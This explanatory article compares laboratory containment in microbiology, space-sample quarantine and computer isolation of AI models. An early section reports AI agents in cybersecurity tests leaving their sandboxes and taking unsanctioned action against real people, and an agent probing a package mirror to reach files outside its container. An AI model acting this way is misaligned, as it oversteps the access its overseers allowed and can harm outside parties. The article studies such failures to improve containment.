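# Air-gapped and contained laboratories for studying hazardous or unknown objects, and how partial isolation fails

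## What does it mean to isolate something in order to study it?

Containment is the practice of keeping a hazardous or unknown object, here called the artefact, away from the outside world while people study it. Microbiologists contain pathogens, planetary scientists contain samples brought back from space, security analysts contain hostile software, and AI developers contain new models whose abilities nobody has yet measured. Biologists and computer engineers developed their methods separately and use different words for them, but both have to get information about the artefact out of the laboratory without letting out the artefact or its effects. An escape happens when the artefact or its effects cross the intended boundary.

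### A vial and a disk

Suppose a laboratory receives a parcel containing an unlabelled vial of cloudy liquid and an unlabelled computer disk. The vial poses a familiar problem, because hospital laboratories routinely take in specimens without knowing what is in them. According to the University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual*, staff can safely do the first processing at the second of four biosafety levels (graded sets of practices, equipment and building features), unless there is a special reason for alarm, such as a suspected haemorrhagic fever. They can do this because they take the same precautions with every blood specimen. The disk might hold holiday photographs, a program that copies itself, or an AI model with the software it needs to act on other computers.

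Before anyone opens either object, it helps to list what could cross the laboratory's boundary.

| Route | The vial | The disk |
|---|---|---|
| People | A worker goes home infected, or with liquid on a sleeve | A technician leaves with a memory stick that has been in the machine |
| Air | Fine droplets from an opened tube drift into a corridor | Very little, though sound can carry a signal |
| Waste | Used gloves, drain water, dead test animals | A discarded drive that still holds the files |
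| Samples | A tube goes to another laboratory for a second opinion | A copy goes to another analyst |
| Data | A genetic sequence, from which a skilled laboratory can rebuild some viruses | Any outgoing file, which may contain the program itself |
| Power | A power cut stops the fans that hold the air inside | A mains cable can carry a faint signal |
| Radio | Nothing from the organism, only readings from wireless instruments | Wi-Fi or Bluetooth in the machine that reads the disk |

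The two columns differ most in the row for data. A microbiologist can kill a sample, measure what is left and send the measurements anywhere. With the disk, the hazard and the findings are both data and travel by the same routes, so an analyst who sends out the findings has to be sure the file contains nothing else.

### Primary and secondary barriers

UNC defines containment as a combination of primary and secondary barriers, working practices and other safety equipment, including protective clothing. A primary barrier encloses the artefact, such as a sealed centrifuge cup or a biological safety cabinet, which is a ventilated enclosure that catches splashes and airborne droplets. A secondary barrier encloses the room around it, with airlocks, controlled ventilation and treatment of waste water. *Principles of Biosafety*, a chapter from an older edition of the standard US handbook, distinguishes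 the two by whom they protect. Primary containment protects the staff and the immediate laboratory, and secondary containment protects everybody outside. The two definitions usually cover the same equipment.

Whether a barrier counts as primary or secondary depends on where the artefact is. A worker who examines a dead animal too large for any cabinet may have only a gown, gloves and a respirator as the primary barrier. For large or loose-housed farm animals, UNC describes laboratories in which the building has to serve as the primary barrier, which leaves fewer layers between the pathogen and the fields. Computer engineers seldom use these terms, but the restricted environment around a suspect program is a primary barrier, and the filters on the surrounding network are a secondary one.

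A laboratory can have the right cabinets and airlocks and still contain hazards poorly. Both texts call strict adherence to standard laboratory technique the most important element of containment. The current edition of the US handbook, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is explicitly advisory and makes risk assessment its core principle, on the ground that no single document could foresee every combination of hazard and remedy.

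### Keeping intruders out and keeping an artefact in

Most security engineering aims to keep intruders out, so a system built for that purpose may not keep an artefact in. An office door that needs a card from the corridor side usually opens from the inside with a push, because people have to be able to leave in a fire. Similarly, office and home routers block connections that a stranger starts from the internet but allow connections that a machine inside starts, since otherwise nobody could load a web page.

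Attackers long ago found a way around devices that block incoming connections. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* describes how an attacker who cannot connect to a machine behind such a device infects the machine with malware by some other means, and the malware then opens an outgoing connection to receive orders. The device works as its makers intended, but they assumed that anything behind it could be trusted.

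In *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference document for internet engineers, Shirey (2007) distinguishes outside attacks, which unauthorised users launch from beyond the perimeter, from inside attacks, in which something with legitimate access uses it in ways nobody approved. A contained program has an insider's access from the start, because analysts have to give it memory, processor time and often files and tools to have anything to observe. Researchers who let intruders break into a decoy network to watch them therefore put a reverse firewall around it, which limits what can leave.

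In a biology laboratory, equipment that protects a sample can endanger the person handling it. A clean bench blows filtered air over the work and out towards the worker, which keeps dust off a culture but would also blow a pathogen into the worker's face. A Class II biological safety cabinet looks similar but protects both the worker and the material. Theft is a separate problem. UNC distinguishes biosafety, which concerns accidental release, from biosecurity, which concerns theft and misuse, and holds that a laboratory needs both.

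### The ladder of computer isolation

A suspect program can be run with more or less separation, and the weakest of the usual options is a restricted process. A process is a single running program, and the operating system gives each one its own private memory. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that programs in this arrangement pass results to each other only through explicit channels such as temporary files. The machine's owner can also withdraw permissions, for example to read certain folders or use the network. The programs still share everything else, including the operating system, the disks, and often the user account.

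The next stronger form of isolation is the container, a group of processes with a limited view of the machine. Linux creates containers with namespaces, which give the group its own files, users and network connections, and control groups, which limit its memory and processor time. A container still runs on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program uses to reach files and the network. A serious flaw in the kernel therefore weakens the isolation of every container on that machine.

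A virtual machine removes that dependence. Software called a hypervisor imitates a whole computer, so the suspect program gets its own operating system. The virtual machine still shares the hypervisor, the physical processor and the memory chips with its host, along with any folder that someone has shared for convenience. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reserves the virtual-machine option in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* for high-risk tests. At the other extreme, AISI's software documentation, *Sandboxes*, includes a "local" setting that runs a model's commands in the same file system as the test, with a warning to use it only when the whole test already runs inside another sandbox. A sandbox is any restricted software environment for untrusted code, so all three levels of isolation count as sandboxes.

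On the fourth rung, the suspect machine gets its own cables and switches. It shares no computer with the office next door, but a gateway usually connects the two networks because someone needs to send in updates and collect logs. The two networks also share administrators, and sometimes the administrators' passwords.

The air gap is at the top. Shirey defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and between which data moves only by hand, under human control. His example is a person carrying a disk across a room. The definition doesn't make clear whether a radio link is allowed, and in a 2022 standards discussion Ben Wilson suggested adding "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022) commented on that discussion in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*. Current usage rules out wireless links. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* defines an air-gapped computer as one that can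 connect neither by wire nor wirelessly. This is the sense that matters for containment, and it excludes the "logical air gaps" of product brochures, which use software to separate systems within one network. Systems separated by a true air gap still share the building, the electricity supply and the person with the disk, and experimenters have shown that sound and stray electromagnetic signals can cross the gap.

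The ladder is misleading in that it ranks how hard it is to break out of a machine but leaves out what the machine may legitimately contact. AISI treats these as separate axes, one for the tools a model may use, one for the host computer and one for the network. If a program needs to reach an outside server, a container with no network connection can confine it better than a virtual machine with open internet access. Pirch and colleagues write that a sandbox works only if it mediates every relevant effect, so protection is no longer complete if even one channel is unfiltered or one helper program runs outside the sandbox.

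### Three forms of partial isolation

Partial isolation is containment that leaves at least one path to the outside, by design or by mistake. By this definition, almost every laboratory is only partially isolated, because its results have to leave. Measuring instruments are also paths. AISI, for example, runs its test software outside the sandbox and sends commands in, and the institute acknowledges that a model might in future use the replies to attack that software. Laboratories differ in how many paths they have, what can pass along each one, and whether anyone is watching. The paths take three forms.

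Laboratories sometimes leave an opening in their isolation on purpose. On 28 July 2026 AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test of AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a command line or a browser. In 10 of 122 runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access to measure the most that the models could do, so no barrier had failed.

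An opening may also exist without anyone's knowledge. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection live, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that supplied the test environment knew. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found it in late July. An opening like this can last for months because nobody guards an opening they don't know exists.

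The remaining form is a service shared by both sides. Before July 2026, OpenAI ran its test containers without direct access to the public registries from which programmers download software packages. The containers instead used an internal mirror, a store of packages that OpenAI hosted. This design is reasonable, and it cuts outside connections from thousands to a handful. But the mirror is connected to both the containers and the outside world, so a flaw in it can link the two. Supposedly separate containers also share the mirror. A biological laboratory has the same arrangement when a contained room and an ordinary one drain into the same treatment plant.

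These forms can overlap in one system, since OpenAI installed its mirror on purpose but did not know about its flaws. The forms differ in what the builders believe. With a deliberate opening, they know the path exists and accept the risk. With an unknown opening, they think there is no path, and with a shared service, they know about the path but are wrong about what can travel along it. Anthropic drew a related distinction between its own models, which had gone through an open path, and OpenAI's, which had exploited a flaw to break a barrier. The distinction is sound, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the comparison. Using an open path takes no skill, so such an escape is evidence about the laboratory more than about the artefact.

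### Passive, self-replicating and searching artefacts

The danger of a gap in containment depends on what is being contained. A passive object, such as a chemical toxin or a mineral sample, moves only when something moves it, and the amount that leaks limits the harm. A self-replicating object, such as a virus or a computer worm, can multiply after it escapes, so the size of the leak doesn't limit the harm. Its escape routes are still fairly predictable, and a microbiologist can list the ways a known pathogen spreads and design the containment to block them.

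An artefact that searches for a way out tries one route, notices the failure and tries another. Human intruders do this, and so do some AI agents. OpenAI described an agent in a May 2026 training run that needed files for a spreadsheet task but could not reach them from inside its container. No one had told it to escape, but it tried to get to the files through the package mirror, one of the few tools it had. An artefact can search like this without any wish for freedom, simply because its task requires something outside the container.

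An artefact that can search for a way out is more likely to escape than one that drifts, even if it is no stronger. Suppose a laboratory has ten possible paths out, each with an independent one per cent chance of being faulty. An artefact that drifts into a single path at random gets out one time in a hundred, while one that tries all ten gets out with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. Real faults are rarely independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but the average quality of the barriers is a poor guide when the artefact can look for the worst one. An artefact can also belong to more than one kind. A worm that scans for vulnerable machines both copies itself and searches, and with an unlabelled disk nobody knows at the start which kind they have.

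### The claim that partial isolation fails

People in several of these fields say, usually after an accident, that partial isolation fails, and the discussion above gives that claim a definite meaning. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security firm LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that giving OpenAI's sandboxed agents access to a caching proxy (a go-between that fetches and stores outside material) was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says that some of the work needed browsing or software packages, and that its controls balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

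The claim that partial isolation fails could mean that any path left open will eventually let the artefact or its effects out, so only complete separation is worth having. It could also mean, more modestly, that people who leave a path open tend to misjudge what can get through it. A good collection of escapes, with their causes, could support the modest claim. Assessing the stronger one requires evidence from laboratories where a path stayed open for years and nothing came out, but this evidence is hard to find because such laboratories have little reason to publish a report.

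## How do biological laboratories choose and build containment?

Microbiologists have worked with material that can kill them for well over a century, and in the United States much of what they have learned about containing it is collected in the handbook *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. The CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, first released the handbook in 1984, and it is now in its sixth edition. It describes the four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, each of which includes nearly everything in the level below.

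### The four biosafety levels

The table summarizes each level. Its entries for the top two levels follow a North Dakota State University (NDSU) chart of the fifth edition, and the sixth edition keeps those features.

| Level | Suitable for | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that don't consistently make healthy adults ill | Hand washing, no food at the bench, care with sharp objects | Open bench; coat, gloves and eye protection as needed | A door, a sink, surfaces that clean easily |
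| BSL-2 | Pathogens that infect people mainly through cuts, splashes or swallowing | Training with pathogens, restricted entry during work, warning signs | A biological safety cabinet for anything that splashes or makes fine droplets | An autoclave (steam steriliser) within reach |
| BSL-3 | Pathogens that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Controlled entry, decontamination of all waste | A cabinet for all open work; respirators where needed | Two sets of self-closing doors, inward airflow, no recirculated exhaust |
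| BSL-4 | Dangerous and exotic pathogens, often fatal, with no vaccine or treatment | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, decontamination of everything that leaves | A sealed cabinet, or an open-fronted one plus an air-supplied suit | A separate building or isolated zone with its own air and waste systems |

BSL-1 mostly requires good housekeeping. BSL-2 adds protection against the most likely routes of infection at that level, which are needle pricks, splashes in the eye and eating with contaminated hands. Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* lists restricted entry during work and a cabinet for every procedure that could create splashes or infectious aerosols, which are droplets fine enough to float. The building itself provides little of the containment, since a pathogen that has to enter through a cut or the mouth is unlikely to spread down the corridor.

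People can catch BSL-3 pathogens by breathing, so the laboratory needs controlled airflow. Fans pull air in from the corridor, so a gap around a door lets clean air in rather than contaminated air out. The two sets of doors keep that flow steady when someone walks through. Nobody can see whether air is moving the right way. According to Michigan State University's slides on the sixth edition, BSL-3 and BSL-4 facilities need testing every year and after any significant modification.

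The extra precautions at BSL-4, the top level, compensate for the lack of a remedy. A worker who breathes in tuberculosis bacteria, which laboratories grow at BSL-3, can usually take antibiotics. BSL-4 is for life-threatening pathogens that may spread through the air and have no vaccine or therapy. Florida State University's *BSL-4* gives the Marburg and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever viruses as examples. Laboratories also handle close relatives of such pathogens at BSL-4 until there is enough data to move them to a lower level.

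Biosafety levels depend on how a pathogen infects people and whether a vaccine exists, as well as on how deadly it is. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but laboratories do routine work with the virus at BSL-2 because it normally infects people through a bite or a wound and because a vaccine exists.

### One sample in a BSL-4 laboratory

Suppose a hospital sends a laboratory blood from a patient who may have Marburg virus disease. The sample travels in three layers: a leakproof tube, a second leakproof container with enough absorbent material to soak up the blood, and a rigid outer box. The outer layers protect anyone near the package in transit if the tube breaks. Laboratory reception staff can remove the outer box, but only someone working inside the containment area opens the two inner containers.

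That area has one of two designs. In a cabinet laboratory, the sample stays in a gas-tight Class III cabinet, and workers reach in through heavy gloves fixed to its wall. In a suit laboratory, workers wear one-piece suits with air fed through a hose and handle the sample in an open-fronted Class II cabinet. Fans keep the Class III cabinet at a lower pressure than the room, so room air rushes in if a glove splits. The hose keeps the suit at a higher pressure than the room, so clean air rushes out if the suit tears. Either way, the worker has some time to deal with the hole before breathing anything dangerous. Neither design helps much against a needle, which goes through glove or suit and delivers the virus under the skin, so laboratories use blunt and plastic tools wherever they can.

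Air pressure falls from room to room on the way in, so any leak draws air towards the hazard. The exhaust passes through two high-efficiency (HEPA) filters in series. Each stops at least 99.97 per cent of particles about 0.3 micrometres across, which is close to the hardest size to catch. Together they would in theory let through at most about one in eleven million of those particles, but the more practical reason for the second filter is that the first may have a torn seal. Controls link the supply and exhaust fans, because if only the supply kept running, it would push contaminated air out through every gap. The fans and controls need electricity, so the building has backup power.

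After a day's work on the tube of blood, used plastic, contaminated liquid and the worker all have to leave the laboratory. Solid waste leaves through an autoclave set into the wall, with a door on each side. An interlock prevents both doors from opening at once, so a technician can't pass an untreated bag straight through. Liquid from sinks and floor drains runs into tanks, where the laboratory sterilises it, usually with heat, before it goes to the public sewer. Without this treatment, the drains could carry contamination out of the building even if every door and filter worked.

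The worker leaves a suit laboratory through a chemical shower that disinfects the outside of the suit, then takes the suit off, showers with soap and water, and dresses. Removing the suit before disinfecting it would transfer whatever was on it to the worker's hands. People in a cabinet laboratory don't need the chemical shower because they never share a space with the virus, but they also change and wash on the way out.

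A shower can't remove a virus that has already got inside a worker, so the laboratory depends on staff to report accidents and fevers, and on a hospital that is ready to isolate them. This is probably the weakest barrier, because a worker who hasn't noticed a mistake, or doesn't want to admit one, can walk out through all the others.

### Inactivation as a barrier

Much of the useful research on a BSL-4 virus happens outside containment. To sequence its genes or analyze it with an expensive instrument, staff first inactivate the virus, which means killing it with heat, chemicals or radiation, and then carry the remains to an ordinary laboratory. If inactivation fails, the cabinets and filters in the BSL-4 building can't protect people outside it. American laboratories have more than once shipped anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead. The sixth edition of the CDC and NIH manual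 *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* added an appendix on inactivation and how to verify it.

Most inactivation treatments kill a proportion of the organisms in each unit of time, so the number of survivors depends on how many there were at the start. Suppose that a heat treatment kills 90 per cent every minute. A laboratory tests it for eight minutes on a sample of 100,000 organisms and nothing grows, as expected, because the average number of survivors is 100,000 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.001. If the laboratory then gives the same treatment to a concentrated culture of 100 million organisms, the average number of survivors is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. Clumps of cells or a coating of blood can protect the organisms, so that even more survive. Because a method that works on one sample may fail on a thicker or dirtier one, a laboratory has to validate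 the method on its own material at the highest concentration it will use.

Verification can miss surviving organisms. Staff try to grow the treated material in conditions that would suit a survivor, but the test uses up the material, so they often test only a portion. If they test a tenth of a batch that contains a single live organism, they will miss it nine times out of ten. A damaged organism may also recover after the test has ended. Careful laboratories therefore treat samples for longer than seems necessary from the tests, and hold each batch until the growth results are in.

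### Matching the level to the work

Microbiologists also sort pathogens into four risk groups, according to how seriously they harm people and whether prevention or treatment exists. Biosafety levels instead describe the conditions for a particular piece of work with a pathogen. People easily confuse the two because both scales run from one to four. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* states that the levels correlate with the groups but are not equivalent to them, and that a risk assessment determines how closely they match in a given case.

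*Coccidioides*, the fungus that causes valley fever, needs different biosafety levels for different work. In soil and in laboratory cultures it grows as a mould with airborne spores, and a single spore can start an infection. Inside a patient it takes another form, which does not spread through the air. According to the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from the biosafety association ABSA International, the sixth edition recommends BSL-3 for growing or handling the spores and for processing soil that may contain them, but BSL-2 is enough for specimens from patients. Studies that infect animals through the lungs need BSL-3 practices, while those that infect them by injection need only the animal version of BSL-2. The fungus in a patient's specimen can turn into the mould if left to grow in a dish, so the hazard can change during the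 work.

The advice on hantaviruses, which wild rodents carry, covers an even wider range of containment levels. Staff can handle blood serum in a BSL-2 room if they follow BSL-3 practices, but they need BSL-3 to grow the virus in cells. They need the animal version of BSL-4 to infect rodents that can carry the virus for long periods, because those animals keep producing it. The required level also depends on the strain. ABSA International notes that laboratories can use one purified strain of *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, at BSL-2, although the species is under strict federal control.

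A laboratory that follows the handbook first considers what the pathogen can do and how it infects people, then the procedure, including the volume, the concentration, and any step that makes aerosols or involves needles or animals. The staff choose a containment level and add any necessary precautions that its standard set lacks. A biosafety professional and usually a committee review the choice before work begins, and the laboratory revisits it when people, equipment or methods change. CDC's *Agent Summary Statements*, the handbook's entries on individual pathogens, recommend levels for specific activities, but only as a starting point for this assessment.

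### The WHO manual

The fourth edition of the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020) no longer uses four fixed levels as the basis for choosing containment. Instead, laboratories gather information, evaluate the risks, develop a strategy to control them, put the controls in place, and review the result. The manual defines risk as the probability that a hazard will cause harm, combined with the severity of that harm. A hazard such as a virus therefore poses little risk in a locked freezer but a great deal in a spinning centrifuge with a cracked lid.

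All laboratories must meet core requirements, such as good technique, trained staff, protective equipment and safe waste treatment. If the risk assessment shows that these aren't enough, the laboratory adds heightened control measures for the particular risk. The small amount of work done with the most dangerous pathogens needs maximum containment, which closely resembles BSL-4. In practice, this approach differs most from the US levels in the middle of the range. A laboratory whose only serious problem is one procedure that makes aerosols can buy a cabinet and improve the ventilation for that procedure, whereas a strict reading of the US levels might require the full set of BSL-3 measures.

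WHO made the change partly to save money. It argues that tying a biosafety level to a pathogen's risk group wastes limited resources, and cites COVID-19, for which people performed rapid tests outside laboratories, technicians ran genetic tests under moderate precautions, and researchers grew the virus under heightened ones. If every test had needed the conditions for growing the virus, mass testing would hardly have been possible. The argument is strongest in poorer countries, because a BSL-3 room needs steady electricity, replacement filters and engineers who understand the airflow. A BSL-3 laboratory with broken ventilation may well be more dangerous than a simple laboratory that works. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* describes the new approach as risk-based rather than prescriptive, and intended to produce locally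 relevant and sustainable measures. WHO also emphasizes training more than before, since good engineering is of little use to people who do not know how to work with it.

The drawback is that more now depends on local judgement. Two competent laboratories can assess the same procedure and reach different conclusions. The people who make the assessment often want to do the experiment, and their employer has to pay for any extra controls, so both have a reason to find the risk acceptable. Inspectors can check in a minute whether a room has two sets of doors, but to check a risk assessment they need to know almost as much about the work as the people who made it.

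The two manuals differ only in part, because American laboratories also have to assess each procedure and can mix levels, as the advice on hantaviruses does. But the US system still gives them a default package to start from. WHO's approach suits well-studied pathogens and experienced staff. Where knowledge is limited or supervision is weak, a fixed package seems safer, since it still provides some protection when the assessment is wrong.

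### US rules since 2025

The handbook is advisory. Binding rules come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and from the conditions that agencies attach to research grants. Those conditions have changed a great deal since May 2025, mainly because of a dispute about gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities).

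On 5 May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. In it, he blamed the Biden administration for insufficient oversight and warned that dangerous gain-of-function research could cause widespread deaths. The order came one day before a 2024 oversight policy was due to take effect. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

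The U.S. government published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 28 July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy, dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by two conditions. First, the work must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, which include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which hosts it can infect, and re-creating an extinct one. Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or the loss of trade in a farm product. If a project only has the potential to lead to one of the seven outcomes, an independent national body must review it before an agency can fund it.

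Under this policy, the government has in effect decided that some artefacts should not be made at all. A laboratory can't get permission by offering better containment, even at BSL-4. Applicants for the reviewed category must submit a risk mitigation plan, but the plan has to change the experiment so that the prohibited version never happens.

Enforcement relies heavily on the researchers. They must state in writing whether their work meets the definitions, and if it may have crossed into the prohibited category, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violations can cost a researcher or institution federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work did not qualify. Companies that take no federal money are outside the ban, but officials strongly encourage them to follow equivalent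 procedures, and not doing so may hurt their chances of getting federal funding and contracts later. In a footnote, the U.S. government acknowledges that stopping such research nationwide would take new legislation.

The government describes the policy as a move from list-based to risk-based oversight, much like WHO's, and scientists disagree about it for similar reasons. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules harder to understand. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson instead welcomes case-by-case review of the grey areas because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do. He writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such experiments.

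Wain-Hobson is right about lists, but the wording does require researchers to make a difficult prediction. An experiment has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, and does not if they would think it possible but highly unlikely. Experts can easily disagree about how likely the outcome of a new experiment is, and the penalties give cautious scientists a reason to avoid the whole area. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease specialists warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

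Much will depend on the agencies' guidance. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue it and another gives them 180, so the deadline falls somewhere between mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. The review body is due by 18 October. The 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous, federally funded gain-of-function research stays in force until the guidance and the review process are in place.

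NIH is also revising its more ordinary biosafety rules. NIH (2025) announced a Biosafety Modernization Initiative on 9 September 2025, and after six regional listening sessions it published a draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) on 19 August 2026. The policy would replace guidelines that date from the 1970s and focus on genetically engineered material. Under those guidelines, a harmless engineered bacterium can receive more NIH oversight than a dangerous natural one. The draft would cover modified organisms, toxins, infectious proteins and natural pathogens that cause human disease, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. It would apply to all work with these materials at any institution that receives NIH money, regardless of who funds the project.

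NIH has asked for comments on whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly for modified organisms, or whether oversight should rest on biosafety levels. An engineered change can make the parent organism's risk group a poor guide to the modified organism's risk. Comments close on 19 October 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the new rules cannot apply before late April 2027.

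## How can an object be contained when its dangers are unknown?

Both biosafety manuals discussed above start from a known hazard, but no manual covers dust from another planet. Nobody knows whether such dust would be dangerous, whether it would cause harm by being inhaled, by escaping through the drains or by damaging crops outside, or how small a particle the filters would have to stop.

### Starting high and stepping down

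The usual approach is to begin with the strictest containment available and relax it as evidence comes in. BSL-4 laboratories treat close relatives of known deadly pathogens this way. Hospital laboratories open blood samples with unknown contents at BSL-2, but they have long experience of what such samples contain. Starting with the strictest containment makes sense for an artefact that belongs to no familiar class.

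The difficulty comes in relaxing containment. Staff have to decide what counts as evidence of safety, and they mostly have tests in which nothing happened. Those tests cover only the harms that somebody thought to test for. If the artefact can copy itself, a laboratory that relaxes containment too early can't undo the mistake by tightening it again. Engineers also designed the strictest containment around known hazards, so it protects best against ordinary viruses and bacteria.

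### The Apollo quarantine

The most elaborate trial of this method came with the Moon landings. In July 1964 the Space Science Board, a scientific panel that advised NASA, held a conference on the risk of bringing organisms back and concluded that nobody could rule out life on the Moon. According to the chronology in the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002), the conference recommended isolating the spacecraft, the samples and the astronauts, with the astronauts held for at least three weeks. Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck* that the scientists thought quarantine both necessary and futile, since people would probably fail to contain a microscopic organism. At best, they expected to slow its release until somebody developed a countermeasure.

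NASA opened the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston in June 1967. It had separate areas for the crew and the rocks, all behind a biological barrier. Biologists planned to use up 1.2 kilograms of lunar material, about 5 per cent of the expected haul, in tests on cultures, plants, eggs and animals. To save material, they looked only for infectious organisms, but the 1964 conference had also warned of organisms that might simply overgrow life on Earth, as crab grass takes over a lawn.

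The crew were to stay in quarantine for 21 days from their first exposure to lunar material, or longer if anyone showed signs of infection or the test organisms reacted badly. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history that Apollo Explorer hosts online, the samples had to be held until all the biological results were in, which would take 50 to 80 days. The crew could therefore go home weeks before biologists finished testing the lunar dust they had breathed.

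#### The capsule at sea

The original plan was to lift the capsule onto an aircraft carrier and open it only after connecting it to a containment unit on board. In October 1966 NASA found that no carrier in the US fleet had a deck crane rated to lift the capsule in high seas with the crew inside, so the astronauts would have to climb out in the water. The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, which represented the federal departments that had a say in the quarantine, accepted this because the capsule's air system would filter out microbes and dust on the way home. Only the astronauts could then still carry contamination, and they could wear isolation suits.

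The reasoning gave too little weight to loose dust in the cabin. The committee raised the dust again in April 1968, after NASA had committed to its mission plan, and NASA responded by having the astronauts vacuum the cabin during the flight. The committee also objected that the capsule would vent air into the atmosphere at 10,000 feet on the way down. NASA calculated a filter would weigh 30 pounds, decided this was too heavy, and left the vent unchanged.

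*Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001), a history that draws on NASA's records, shows that the committee knew opening the capsule at sea would compromise containment. Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences, said it made the rest of the programme pointless. The chairman, David Sencer, protested in writing in April 1969 that the plan violated the concept of containment, but then accepted it for the first mission. NASA's engineers had serious reasons for the plan. One astronaut had nearly drowned when an earlier capsule sank, and they expected that filters on the floating capsule would make it unbearably hot for the crew within about twelve minutes.

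Apollo 11 came down in the Pacific on 24 July 1969. Divers passed isolation suits through the hatch, disinfected the area around it, and sprayed the astronauts as they climbed into a raft. The astronauts later found salt water inside the suits, which suggests the suits leaked.

#### The laboratory in Houston

Rehearsals had already shown that the laboratory leaked too. A ten-day exercise in October 1968 revealed 82 faults, many of them in the vacuum chamber where technicians would open the sample boxes through built-in gloves. An inspection in December listed 140 deficiencies. During a full-scale rehearsal in March 1969, none of the laboratories completed its work without a break in containment.

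John Hodge, who had led the December inspection, suggested testing the building with the bacterium that causes Q fever, which seldom kills but incapacitates people for days. NASA's managers objected strongly, and the committee advised against it, because the test could have made much of Houston ill and the building would probably never hold a lunar organism. The decision was reasonable, but it left the laboratory without a realistic test. Officials signed the last certificate of readiness less than 24 hours before splashdown.

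The real work went much like the rehearsals. On 25 July a technician picked up a film magazine that Buzz Aldrin had dropped on the Moon and found his hand covered in black dust. Two people went into quarantine after a glove in the vacuum system ruptured on 1 August, and four more followed after an autoclave leaked on 5 August. In December, a glove was cut while staff examined the Apollo 12 rocks. Eleven people went into the crew quarters, filling them beyond capacity, and others who had been in the area ran off before the guards arrived.

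Accounts differ on how many people the leaks exposed. Carter counts two breaks in containment and six people quarantined during Apollo 11. According to Scoles, Degroot (2023) counted 24 exposed workers in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, an archival study in the history journal *Isis*. Both counts may be too low, because the National Research Council found that many breaches went unreported. Much of the staff, especially the physical scientists, thought the Moon was obviously sterile. They had also watched NASA open the capsule at sea, and saw little point in putting up with glove boxes and showers in Houston to contain something that might already be in the Pacific.

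When an unknown object is probably harmless, the staff studying it have to put up with the same discomfort as staff in a Marburg laboratory, for a reason most of them don't believe. Simply ordering them to do so doesn't work well. This problem is specific to unknown hazards, since people who work with Marburg already know the virus exists.

#### What the harmless outcome shows

Nobody fell ill, and the animals and plants showed no sign of infection. Carter concludes that the laboratory "functioned well as a containment facility", but calls it debatable whether the building could have held a deadly organism. The National Research Council concludes that the quarantine "would have to be judged a failure", because a lethal lunar microbe would have infected the Earth in two places, the ocean and Houston. The council is surely right about the whole journey from the Pacific to the laboratory, but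 Carter was judging the building, which partly explains the difference.

The lack of an outbreak is almost no evidence of how good the containment was. If there was one chance in a thousand before the flight that the samples held a dangerous organism, the probability of no outbreak was 100 per cent with perfect containment and still 99.9 per cent with containment that always leaked. Degroot makes the same point, writing that the protocol looked like a success "only because it was not needed". The leaks are much better evidence, because lunar dust was visible and was found where it should not have been.

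Degroot, quoted in CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms* (2023), goes further and says that the flawed protocol would have accelerated the release of lunar microbes instead of delaying it. That is harder to accept, because without any quarantine the crew would presumably have gone straight from the ship to their families. Leaky containment can still delay a release a little, which was all that the scientists of 1964 had hoped for.

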